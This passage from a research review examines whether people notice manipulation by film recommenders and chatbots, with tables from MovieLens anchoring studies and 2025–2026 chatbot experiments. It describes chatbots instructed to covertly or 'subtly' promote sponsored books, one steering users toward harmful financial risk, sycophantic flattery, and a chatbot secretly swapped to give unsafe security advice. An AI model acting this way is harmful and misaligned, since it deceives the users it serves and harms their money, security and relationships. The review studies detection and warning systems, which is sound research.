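| Say that the site steered them | 30% | 32% |
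| Pick the right studio out of five | 20% | 21% |

Users of the altered site trust it less, but they are hardly more likely than users of the honest site to say that it steered them, and they pick the right studio about as often as they would by guessing. They detect the manipulation only in the sense that their ratings fall. They would not know which films to be wary of, and they might blame the site's software rather than suspect deliberate steering. Of the altered site's users, 32% said that it steered them, but nearly as many people said the same of the honest site, so without a control group the 32% would look like evidence of detection.

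Raised predictions are also inaccurate, and people may rate a site lower just because it is often wrong. To separate this effect from a reaction to favouritism, researchers can show a third group predictions with random errors of the same size that favour no studio. If this group's trust falls as much as that of the users who saw one studio's films promoted, the lower ratings are a response to inaccuracy, not favouritism.

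The questions should run from general to specific, because asking which studio the site promoted reveals that it promoted one. The groups also have to be large enough that finding no difference between them is informative. If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, a researcher needs about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.4 points. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share who say the site steered them takes about 350 per group.

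### Skewed predictions on MovieLens

For *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues ran two experiments that showed users of the film site MovieLens skewed predictions. In one, users re-rated films while the site displayed what looked like its prediction. The number was actually the user's own earlier rating, either unchanged or raised or lowered by one point. In the other, users rated films they had not yet rated on the site, and the researchers again skewed some of the displayed predictions.

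In both experiments, users' item ratings moved towards the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate, but users who saw skewed predictions were less satisfied with the system. The paper's claim that "users can detect systems that manipulate predictions" is based on this lower satisfaction, so it concerns only the first level of detection. Satisfaction also differs from trust, although a user who is unhappy with a site's predictions will probably trust them less.

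The skewing also didn't promote any film or studio that users could identify because, as Sami describes it, the researchers raised, lowered or left alone the predictions at random. This resembles the group with random errors in the design above. The experiments are therefore good evidence that users respond to inaccurate predictions, but they don't show that users would recognise a site working for a seller.

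False predictions can both influence users and put them off, because a user can move part of the way towards a prediction and still see that it is wrong. Someone who would have given a film three stars, and sees a prediction of four, may settle on three and a half. The prediction has raised the rating by half a star but still looks half a star too high. A researcher who looked only at the item ratings would conclude that the site had fooled its users, the opposite of what satisfaction alone would suggest.

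### Predictions for something just watched

People who re-rate a film have to remember how much they liked it, and a displayed number might just fill gaps in their memory. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues removed most of this problem by having people rate television programmes and jokes immediately after seeing them. They were looking for anchoring, in which a number that people see first pulls their own estimate towards it. In a classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people how many African countries belonged to the United Nations, and the answers moved towards the number on the wheel.

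In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars, in half-star steps. The researchers told most of them that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 1.5 or 4.5 stars, but both numbers were made up. Some people saw the number before the episode, and others saw it afterwards, just before rating it. The researchers told two further groups that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative. The table shows average ratings from groups of 28 to 31 people.

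| When and how the prediction appeared | Predicted 1.5 | Predicted 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, described as tentative | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave an average of 3.22.

The timing of the prediction made no significant difference. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that the prediction affects people while they are deciding on a rating and does not change how they experience the episode. If so, people who privately thought the episode was poor could still notice that the prediction was wrong. But groups of about 30 are too small to rule out a moderate effect of timing. A better test would be to have people rate the episode again some weeks later without a prediction. If the effect had vanished, the prediction had probably changed only their first answer.

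The tentative prediction had no significant effect, and the researchers conclude that people are influenced less by a system they consider unreliable. This would link item ratings to trust, since a less trusted recommender would distort them less. However, the difference between the two descriptions could easily have arisen by chance. The gap was 0.45 stars smaller with the tentative description, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.35 stars, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The paper also reports the effect of the tentative prediction as 0.16 standard deviations, whereas its averages give about 0.27.

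The second experiment used a real recommender. Each of 197 people watched a programme that was new to them and for which the system had predicted between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. Some saw this prediction unchanged, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw none. The researchers then subtracted the system's original prediction from each person's rating:

- 0.40 stars on average after a raised prediction
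- 0.13 after an unchanged prediction
- 0.14 with no prediction
- −0.12 after a lowered prediction.

Seeing the honest prediction therefore made no difference to the average, while the raised and lowered predictions pulled ratings apart by 0.52 stars.

The third experiment tested whether a larger distortion has a larger effect. Each of 61 people first rated 50 jokes, so that the recommender could predict their ratings, and then rated 40 more with predictions displayed. Ten of these predictions were unaltered, and the other 30 were raised or lowered by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. On average, ratings moved by 0.35 stars for every star of distortion, in both directions. The effect varied widely between people. The correlation between the distortion and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people followed the predictions closely while others ignored them or moved slightly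 the other way.

The later journal article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), reaches the same conclusions about anchoring and perceived reliability. These experiments compared people's ratings of programmes and jokes to measure how predictions influenced them. They didn't measure whether people noticed false predictions, and they can't show whether people who saw them thought worse of the recommender.

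### Changing how the site displays predictions

A site might reduce anchoring by displaying its predictions differently. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, compared seven ways to display predicted ratings, again for jokes. They raised some predictions by one star, lowered others by one star and left the rest unchanged. The table shows how much higher people's ratings were after raised predictions than after lowered ones.

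| Display | Gap in ratings (stars) |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary (two possible signs) | 0.45 |

None of the displays removed the bias. The gaps compare ratings given under predictions two stars apart, so the 0.80-star gap for the precise number is an effect of about 0.40 stars for each star of distortion. This is close to the 0.35 from the earlier joke experiment. A binary display moved ratings by about 0.22 stars for each star of distortion.

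Only the binary display and the vague graphic had significantly smaller effects than the precise number. Numbers had a larger effect than graphics overall, but whether the prediction was precise or vague made no detectable difference.

In a follow-up experiment, people saw a prediction as either a number or a graphic, and gave their own rating in one of the same two formats. When the formats matched, the gap between ratings given after raised and lowered predictions was 0.79 stars for numbers and 0.70 for graphics. When they didn't match, the gap was 0.49 or 0.55. Part of the effect may therefore come from how easily people can carry a displayed value over into their answer. This time, graphics did not reliably reduce the bias compared with numbers, so a site can't count on them to do so.

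A display that influences people less may also make false predictions harder to notice. A viewer who would give a film three stars can see that a prediction of 4.6 is far too high. If the site shows only a thumbs up, the viewer can't tell whether it predicted 3.2 or 4.6. A researcher could test this by having each person use a single display, with either honest or skewed predictions, and then rate the recommender. The 2019 study asked participants how accurate and useful they found the predictions, but each had seen raised, lowered and unchanged ones, so there was no comparison group that saw only unchanged predictions.

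### How a false prediction seems to come true

Film sites often judge their predictions against the ratings users give later. If the predictions influence those ratings, the comparison is unfair. Suppose viewers would give a film three stars on average without seeing a prediction, and that they respond to predictions as the people in the joke experiment did.

1. The site displays a prediction of four stars, which is one star too high.
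2. The viewers' ratings rise by 0.35 stars, to an average of 3.35.
3. The site compares its prediction with these ratings and finds an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1.
4. The site stores the ratings as evidence of what viewers like, and uses them to predict what other people will enjoy.

The published figures from the joke experiment show the same thing. When the researchers raised predictions by 1.5 stars, people's ratings averaged 0.53 stars above the system's original predictions, so the displayed predictions seemed only 0.97 stars too high. Ratings from people who saw no prediction averaged 0.04 stars below the original predictions, so the true error was about 1.54 stars. The influenced ratings made the system's bias seem more than a third smaller than it was.

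An honest system seems to gain much less from influencing ratings. In the joke experiment, the differences between ratings and honest predictions had a standard deviation of 0.97 stars when people saw the predictions and 1.07 when they didn't. In the second television experiment, the figures were 0.96 and 0.94. The joke comparison is rough because the researchers selected the two sets of jokes differently. Still, influenced ratings may overstate a manipulated system's accuracy more than an honest one's.

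The distorted ratings can also outlast the manipulation, an effect Sami calls "(somewhat) self-sustaining". For the three-star film, though, the distortion soon fades. If the site stops adding a star and shows each new group of viewers the previous group's average, the second group sees 3.35 and gives 3.12, and the third sees 3.12 and gives 3.04.

If the site instead adds a star to the latest average every time, the ratings climb to about 3.54 and stay there. The site then displays 4.54 for a three-star film and measures an error of one star, although the true error is 1.54. Real recommenders combine many old ratings of many films, so both the climb and the recovery would probably take longer.

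Ratings influenced by a site's predictions also make it harder to tell which users have similar tastes, and many recommenders rely on that similarity to make their predictions. Two viewers may both give a film four stars, one because they loved it and the other because the site had predicted five. Adomavicius and colleagues ask whether two such viewers really have similar preferences. If the site treats them as similar, it may recommend the first viewer's favourites to the second, who has shown no interest in them.

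One remedy is to correct the ratings afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* proposes an algorithm that adjusts ratings known to be biased. In the simple example, anyone who knows that the site displayed 4, viewers gave 3.35 and predictions have a pull of 0.35 can recover the unprompted average:

(3.35 − 0.35 × 4)/(1 − 0.35) = 3.0.

This correction works only for averages. If a viewer ignores predictions and thinks the film is worth three and a half stars, it would wrongly change their rating to 3.23. The calculation also requires the site to have kept a record of what each viewer saw.

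A simpler method is to collect some ratings without showing a prediction. In the 2019 study, participants rated a set of jokes this way, and the average prediction was within 0.005 stars of the average rating, so the system was not biased upwards or downwards overall. Individual predictions could still be well off. They missed by an average of 0.68 stars when the researchers tested the system on ratings it had not learned from. A film site could likewise hide its predictions for a random sample of films and measure its accuracy only on those.

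### What film users can check

Users of a film recommender have a good chance of noticing a false prediction because they know their own taste, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually has nothing to check the answer against. The users who re-rated films for Cosley and colleagues were especially likely to notice, because they had already seen and rated the films. If they remembered giving a film three stars, they could tell that a prediction of two was wrong.

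People can also check predictions for films they haven't seen, though less reliably. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) explains that users have opinions about goods they have not yet consumed. A viewer who hates horror films will doubt a five-star prediction for one without watching it. But an opinion based on a trailer or a friend's remark is easier to change than one based on the film itself, so the viewer may accept the site's prediction instead.

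Even with films they have seen, users can't learn much from a single prediction, because honest predictions are often wrong too. Suppose an honest site's predictions miss a user's ratings with a standard deviation of one star, roughly as in the joke experiment. If a site adds a star to every prediction, its predictions will seem about 0.65 stars too high, since the user's ratings move 0.35 stars towards them. An honest site would miss by at least that much about half the time.

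A site's unintended prediction errors average out over many films. After 16 films, their average would have a standard error of 0.25 stars, so a user who kept a tally would notice a steady excess of 0.65 stars. If the site raised its predictions for only one film in ten, the user would have to rate about 160 films to see 16 raised predictions, and would not know which ones to compare with the rest. Raised predictions for a few films are therefore much harder to detect than the random skew on MovieLens, which affected films of every kind.

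If a list of recommendations includes films the user already likes, that is some evidence that the user will like the other films on it, as *Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends* also argues. This holds only if the site treats all films alike. A dishonest site could list several of the user's favourites and place a film it was paid to promote among the unfamiliar titles. The favourites would raise the user's trust without making the promoted film any better.

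A site can also steer people without making any false predictions. For instance, it can leave films out, and viewers can't compare a missing film with their own taste. Adomavicius and colleagues cite a report that Netflix filtered its recommendations by availability to manage its stock. Every film on such a list might suit the viewer well, so the viewer couldn't tell from the list's accuracy that the company's needs had shaped it.

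Another method is to add an option that makes a different one look better. Teppan and Felfernig, in *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011), asked people how they would invest €5,000. Some chose between public bonds, gold and mixed funds, while others could also choose shares, which had a higher return but much more risk. Adding shares made mixed funds a middle option, and significantly more people chose them. Both groups saw the same descriptions of the funds, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the influence.

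A researcher should alter recommendations the way a real seller would. An experiment with inflated star ratings will probably make it look too easy to detect a site hiding rival products, because users can see the inflated ratings. To test whether users notice missing films, the researcher could remove the films of one studio's rivals from the list for a random half of the users, then ask everyone to rate their trust, say whether the site steered them, and name the studio it favoured.

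## Testing whether users notice manipulation by conversational AI

A film site can mislead people by showing a false number or leaving out a title. A chatbot can also write glowing descriptions, answer objections and agree with whatever the user already thinks. Researchers can test whether people notice by using the same design as for films, with a control group and questions about all three levels of detection.

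### Chatbots that promoted sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 e-book readers in the United States to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book, or could take a dollar instead. Unknown to most of them, a random fifth of the books on display counted as sponsored. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

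- **Search placement:** a search page put sponsored books at the top of the results.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's neutral descriptions.
- **Persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to talk people into choosing the sponsored book without revealing this aim.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot had similar instructions, but participants read a warning that it would promote some books, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.
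- **Hidden persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade subtly enough that people would not notice.

The chatbots ran on five different language models, which did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of the books from their session and marked the ones the system seemed to favour. Each participant's detection score was the share of marked books that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

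| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Accuracy of marked books | Detection score | Overall experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% | 3.85 |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% | 4.16 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% | 4.03 |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% | 4.08 |

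The average detection score is roughly the share of people who reported bias multiplied by the accuracy of their marks. For the persuasion version, this is 0.223 × 0.801, or 17.9%. The score is low mainly because most people reported no bias. Those who did usually marked the books the chatbot was promoting. With search placement, people who reported bias marked the right books only slightly more often than the 20% they would get by guessing.

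The detection score measures what share of the books a person marked were sponsored, so a score of 17.9% does not mean that exactly 17.9% of people found the sponsored books. Someone who marks three books, only one of them sponsored, scores a third, while someone who sees four sponsored books and marks just one of them scores 100%.

The question about bias may also miss some of what people noticed. When the persuasion was labelled, 60% said they had noticed no bias, even though everyone had read a warning and every sponsored book had a label. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not take them into account when judging the chatbot. Some may not have considered open advertising to be bias. It would be clearer to ask whether the chatbot had tried to get them to choose particular books.

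The labels did little to protect people. The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels than with unlabelled persuasion, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison is also slightly weaker because the labelled and hidden versions were tested in a second experiment, which began two weeks after the first ended.

Salvi and colleagues asked about trust in AI only before the task, so the closest measure to a trust rating afterwards is how people rated their experience. Users of all four chatbots rated it significantly higher than users of the search page did. On a separate satisfaction score, the difference was significant only for chat placement and unlabelled persuasion. These comparisons mix the effect of promotion with the appeal of a chatbot, so comparing the persuasive chatbot with the neutral one is more informative. Their average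 ratings were almost identical, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.13 to +0.13 points.

An average rating can hide the reactions of the few people who notice bias. About 12 percentage points more people reported bias with the persuasive chatbot than with the neutral one. If noticing the bias lowered each of these people's ratings by a full point, the average would fall by only 0.12 points, which is within that interval. Researchers should therefore also compare how many people gave very low ratings.

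### False alarms and d′

Some people will report bias in a system that has none, perhaps because they distrust all online shops or disliked the results. These reports are false alarms. A higher share of correct reports, or hits, may mean that people have become better at noticing manipulation, or only more willing to suspect it.

Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, separates these two explanations. It assumes that each person has some degree of suspicion and reports bias when it passes a threshold. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the difference in average suspicion between users of a manipulated system and users of an honest one, in standard deviations:

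d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. If people can't tell the two systems apart, d′ is 0.

With search placement as the comparison, d′ for the persuasive chatbot is z(0.223) − z(0.117) = −0.76 + 1.19 = 0.43. If we picked one user of each system at random, the user of the persuasive chatbot would be the more suspicious one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

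| Version | d′ compared with search placement | d′ compared with chat placement |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Labelled persuasion | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Hidden persuasion | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 0.1, so people may not have noticed hidden persuasion at all.

Suppose a news story about dishonest chatbots makes everyone more suspicious, and a year later 50% of users report bias in the persuasive chatbot, up from 22.3%. If 33% now report bias in the comparison system, d′ is still 0.43, and people are no better at telling the two apart despite the large rise in reports.

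Both comparison systems also promoted sponsored books by putting them first, so neither group is a clean control. Anyone who noticed this and reported bias was right, so the true false-alarm rates are probably lower than 11.7% and 10.7%. The accuracy of the marked books allows a rough correction. If people who noticed the promotion always marked the right books and everyone else guessed, about 5.5% of those who reported bias with search placement had noticed it (0.055 + 0.945 × 0.20 = 0.244). Removing them lowers the false-alarm rate to 11.1% and raises d′ for the persuasive chatbot to 0.46. The same correction for chat placement gives a false-alarm rate of 8.3% and a d′ of 0.62. A control group whose books appeared in random order would make this correction unnecessary.

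### Good ratings for a harmful adviser

The sponsored books matched what people had asked for, so choosing one did them little harm. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a chatbot instructed to steer people towards a harmful outcome, such as taking high financial risks, without revealing this. They had 488 people ask the chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, each sending between seven and ten messages.

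For 238 participants, an interface called DISARM began disclosing the manipulation after the chatbot's third reply. It warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could click on a reply to see the manipulative wording, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 used the same chatbot without these disclosures. Before learning the purpose of the study, everyone rated the chatbot and its advice from 1 to 7.

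| Statement or quality | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| Sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 |
| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| Advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Would act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

Without disclosure, people rated the chatbot's intentions 5.02, a full point above the middle of the scale. Their agreement with a statement that served the chatbot's hidden aim rose by an average of 15.3 points out of 100. A company that looked only at the rating would have no reason to suspect that its chatbot was harming people.

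This does not prove that the manipulation left the ratings unchanged, because nobody in the study used an honest chatbot, which might have scored 5.1 or 6.0. The only rough baseline comes from questions about AI assistants in general that participants answered before the conversation. Those who later saw no disclosures rated assistants 4.60 on average for having users' best interests in mind and 5.03 for being honest about their aims. The harmful chatbot's 5.02 for good intentions looks normal beside these averages, although the questions differ.

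To use a drop in trust ratings as a warning of manipulation, a company would need earlier ratings of the same chatbot from a time when it was known to be honest. With answers as varied as these, the company would need about 290 ratings from before a change and another 290 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.4 points in the average rating. If the chatbot had been manipulative from the start, there would be no drop to detect.

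### Flattery can raise trust

Some manipulated output makes people trust a system more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter users and take their side. In an experiment with live conversations about personal conflicts, sycophancy raised ratings of both performance trust and moral trust by about 0.3 points, after controlling for participants' background, personality and attitudes to AI. Participants also rated themselves 0.5 points more likely to use the sycophantic assistant again.

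The same people became 1.1 points surer that they were in the right and 0.5 points less inclined to repair the relationship. Sycophancy therefore made the advice worse for their relationships while making the assistant seem more trustworthy. Asking about trust in the assistant's morality separately from trust in its performance did not help, because both rose together.

Researchers can't rely on trust ratings to detect a fault that raises those ratings, such as flattery. Flattery could also hide other faults. If an update makes an assistant less accurate, which lowers its average rating by 0.3 points, and more flattering, which raises it by 0.3, the average stays the same. A researcher who suspects flattery should measure its effects directly, for example by checking whether the assistant gives the same verdict on a quarrel when the other party describes it.

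### How people explain odd behaviour away

People may notice something strange without suspecting manipulation. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people used a chatbot to set up the security of a work laptop. The five tasks covered passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, encryption and the screen lock. The researchers used a chatbot designed to give good advice for the first three tasks, then secretly replaced it with one trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock.

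Participants rated the trustworthiness of the instructions from 1 to 5 after each task, and the researchers sorted the answers into trust and distrust. They counted trust in 34 of 42 cases with the good chatbot (81%) and in 11 of 28 with the bad one (39%). People therefore detected the change in the sense that their ratings fell. But none of them reported suspecting a deception, and they followed bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks. (The paper also states that eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some, which would make 20 tasks.)

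The fall in trust is less certain than it appears from these figures. When someone gave the middle rating of 3, the researchers used that person's comments and actions to decide whether to count it as trust, so the trust figures are not independent of behaviour. Participants also always used the bad chatbot last, and no control group used the good one throughout.

The participants' comments show how they made sense of bad advice. One person who was told to turn off the screen lock thought the chatbot was trying to save time and had forgotten about security. Another thought that running several antivirus programs at once was "a smart move", because several defences sound better than one, although such programs can interfere with each other. A third had little confidence in the firewall advice but followed it because they had no experience with firewalls.

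Accurate directions also made bad advice more believable. One participant's rating rose from 2 to 3 after the chatbot advised disabling the screen lock, apparently because the chatbot had correctly explained where to find the setting. People can easily check whether a button is where the chatbot said, and they seem to treat correct directions as evidence that the advice is good.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about "dark patterns", a term for designs that mislead or pressure users. Each person read 11 short scenarios with two chatbot replies side by side, one of them manipulative and one neutral. The interviewer asked whether either reply, or neither, felt manipulative. Recognition depended heavily on the type of manipulation:

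- 31 people recognised unrequested recommendations of particular brands.
- 29 recognised a chatbot posing as a licensed professional.
- 19 recognised padding, in which the chatbot gives a needlessly long answer.
- 17 recognised excessive flattery.

The interviews suggest three reasons why people missed manipulation. Some mistook it for ordinary chatbot behaviour, reading flattery as politeness and padding as thoroughness. Some focused on getting an answer and ignored how the chatbot delivered it. Others trusted the chatbot more than their own judgement, like the participant who took a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact".

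The overall recognition rate is unclear. Shi and colleagues report that people recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but also that they recognised about 7.5 of the 11 types of manipulation on average (68%). The higher figure may include people who agreed that a reply was manipulative after the interviewer explained the type to them. A later count lists 25 people as recognising flattery, instead of 17.

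People who recognised manipulation still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases. Only one of the 31 people who recognised brand promotion preferred it, compared with 8 of the 25 in the later count for flattery. Some of them saw flattery as harmless or enjoyed it. A high rating can therefore come from someone who has noticed the manipulation and doesn't mind it.

### Why people noticed false film predictions more easily

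In the MovieLens experiments by Cosley and colleagues, skewed predictions made users less satisfied. Most of the chatbot studies found less evidence that users noticed manipulation, probably in part because they had less to check the output against.

| Study | Alteration | What people could check it against | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosley and colleagues | Film predictions too high or too low | Their own taste in films | Satisfaction fell |
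| Lit and colleagues | Unsafe security advice | General knowledge, for some tasks | Trust fell |
| Salvi and colleagues | Persuasive descriptions of sponsored books | Very little during the task | No clear change |
| Cheng and colleagues | Flattery and agreement | The other person's view of the conflict, if they knew it | Trust rose |

The security study supports this explanation, because people were more suspicious of advice on subjects they knew something about. Only one of six people trusted the bad advice about screen locks and one of five trusted the advice about encryption, while four of six trusted the advice about antivirus software. But familiarity was not always enough, since two of the five people whose answers the researchers classified trusted the advice to use a very short password.

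Detection also depends on how visible the alteration is. Viewers can easily tell that a five-star prediction is wrong for a film they hated. The shopping chatbots rarely contradicted the catalogue, but they wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others and were far more likely to add caveats or warnings to the rival books. When told to hide their persuasion, they cut the difference to 29 words. A shopper who reads a dull description of a rival book can't tell whether the book is dull or the chatbot made it sound that way.

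Shi and colleagues showed interviewees a neutral reply next to the manipulative one, which may be why 31 of 34 recognised brand promotion, while only 22.3% of shoppers using the persuasive chatbot reported bias. One interviewee found a chatbot's praise for stopping medication heart-warming until she read the more responsible reply. Real users see only one reply, so the high recognition rates probably overstate what they would notice. Recognition may also have been high because the interviewers asked about manipulation after every scenario and the promotion consisted of unrequested product links.

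The two kinds of study also found different levels of detection. For the film users, the only evidence is lower ratings. Among the book shoppers, average ratings stayed the same, but a minority both reported bias and identified the promoted books. People therefore don't have to pass through the three levels in order, and a study that measures only one level can miss detection at another.

To test whether people notice bias more often when they can check claims against their own knowledge, researchers could have a persuasive chatbot describe books that participants have already read. If many more people then reported bias, unfamiliarity with the books would explain much of the low detection rates in the shopping experiment. If not, people may be poor at noticing persuasive language even when they know the subject.

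### Disclosure, feedback and blanket distrust

Ratings change when people learn what a chatbot is doing. In the study by Smith and colleagues, disclosure lowered the rating of the chatbot's good intentions by 1.5 points and reduced the average belief change by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. The chatbot's capability rating fell less than its ethics rating.

Participants who had seen no disclosures rated the same advice again after the researchers revealed the hidden aim. Their average rating of its accuracy fell from 4.91 to 3.93, and their rating of its bias rose from 4.30 to 5.28. The conversation had not changed, so their earlier ratings depended partly on not knowing about the manipulation. Feedback can have a similar effect. People rated an assistant that was never right as much less reliable when Jones and colleagues told them the correct answers.

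However, people may have been repeating what the researchers had just told them. Someone who reads that a chatbot is manipulative and then has to rate its ethics can easily guess the expected answer. The smaller change in beliefs is harder to explain this way, although beliefs are also self-reported. Even with the disclosures, people confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages, and 40.5% of messages contained no resistance.

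DISARM's detailed disclosures may have protected people better than the bookshop's labels because they explained how each reply might influence the reader and what aim it served, while a "Sponsored" label only identifies the sponsored product. But people also had more reason to resist harmful advice than to reject a good book that happened to be sponsored. When Salvi and colleagues finally revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions, even the one with labels. Most people who had chosen to keep their book still did.

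DISARM also used information that an ordinary warning system wouldn't have. Before each reply, the chatbot produced a plan naming its tactic and hidden aim, and the interface displayed information from that plan. Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled 100 replies. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (0.01 to 0.11). Ordinary users can hardly be expected to spot manipulation if people who are looking for it can't agree on where it occurs, and an automatic warning system would often be wrong.

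Wrong warnings could lead to blanket distrust, in which people trust honest systems less as well as manipulative ones. The study found signs of this. After learning about the hidden aim, people rated AI assistants in general as less competent and less honest than before the conversation, whether or not they had seen disclosures. For example, the average rating of assistants' honesty about their aims fell from 5.03 to 4.52 without disclosures and from 4.83 to 4.26 with them. Belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell clearly only among people who had seen the disclosures, from 4.61 to 4.18. Because the second set of ratings followed both the conversation and the researchers' explanation, we can't tell how much each contributed to the general fall.

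Smith and colleagues did not test how warnings affect ratings of an honest chatbot, so their study does not show whether warnings help people tell honest chatbots from manipulative ones. The table combines rounded ratings of good intentions from their study with invented ratings for an honest chatbot.

| | No warnings | Warnings that help | Warnings that cause blanket distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
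| Honest chatbot (invented) | 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Manipulative chatbot | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

In both the last two columns, warnings lower the manipulative chatbot's rating by 1.5 points, so a study of that chatbot alone would find the warnings equally effective in both cases. But in the last column, people are no better at telling the chatbots apart than without warnings. A fair test of a warning system would randomly assign people to an honest or a manipulative chatbot, with or without warnings, and include some of the false warnings a real detector would produce.
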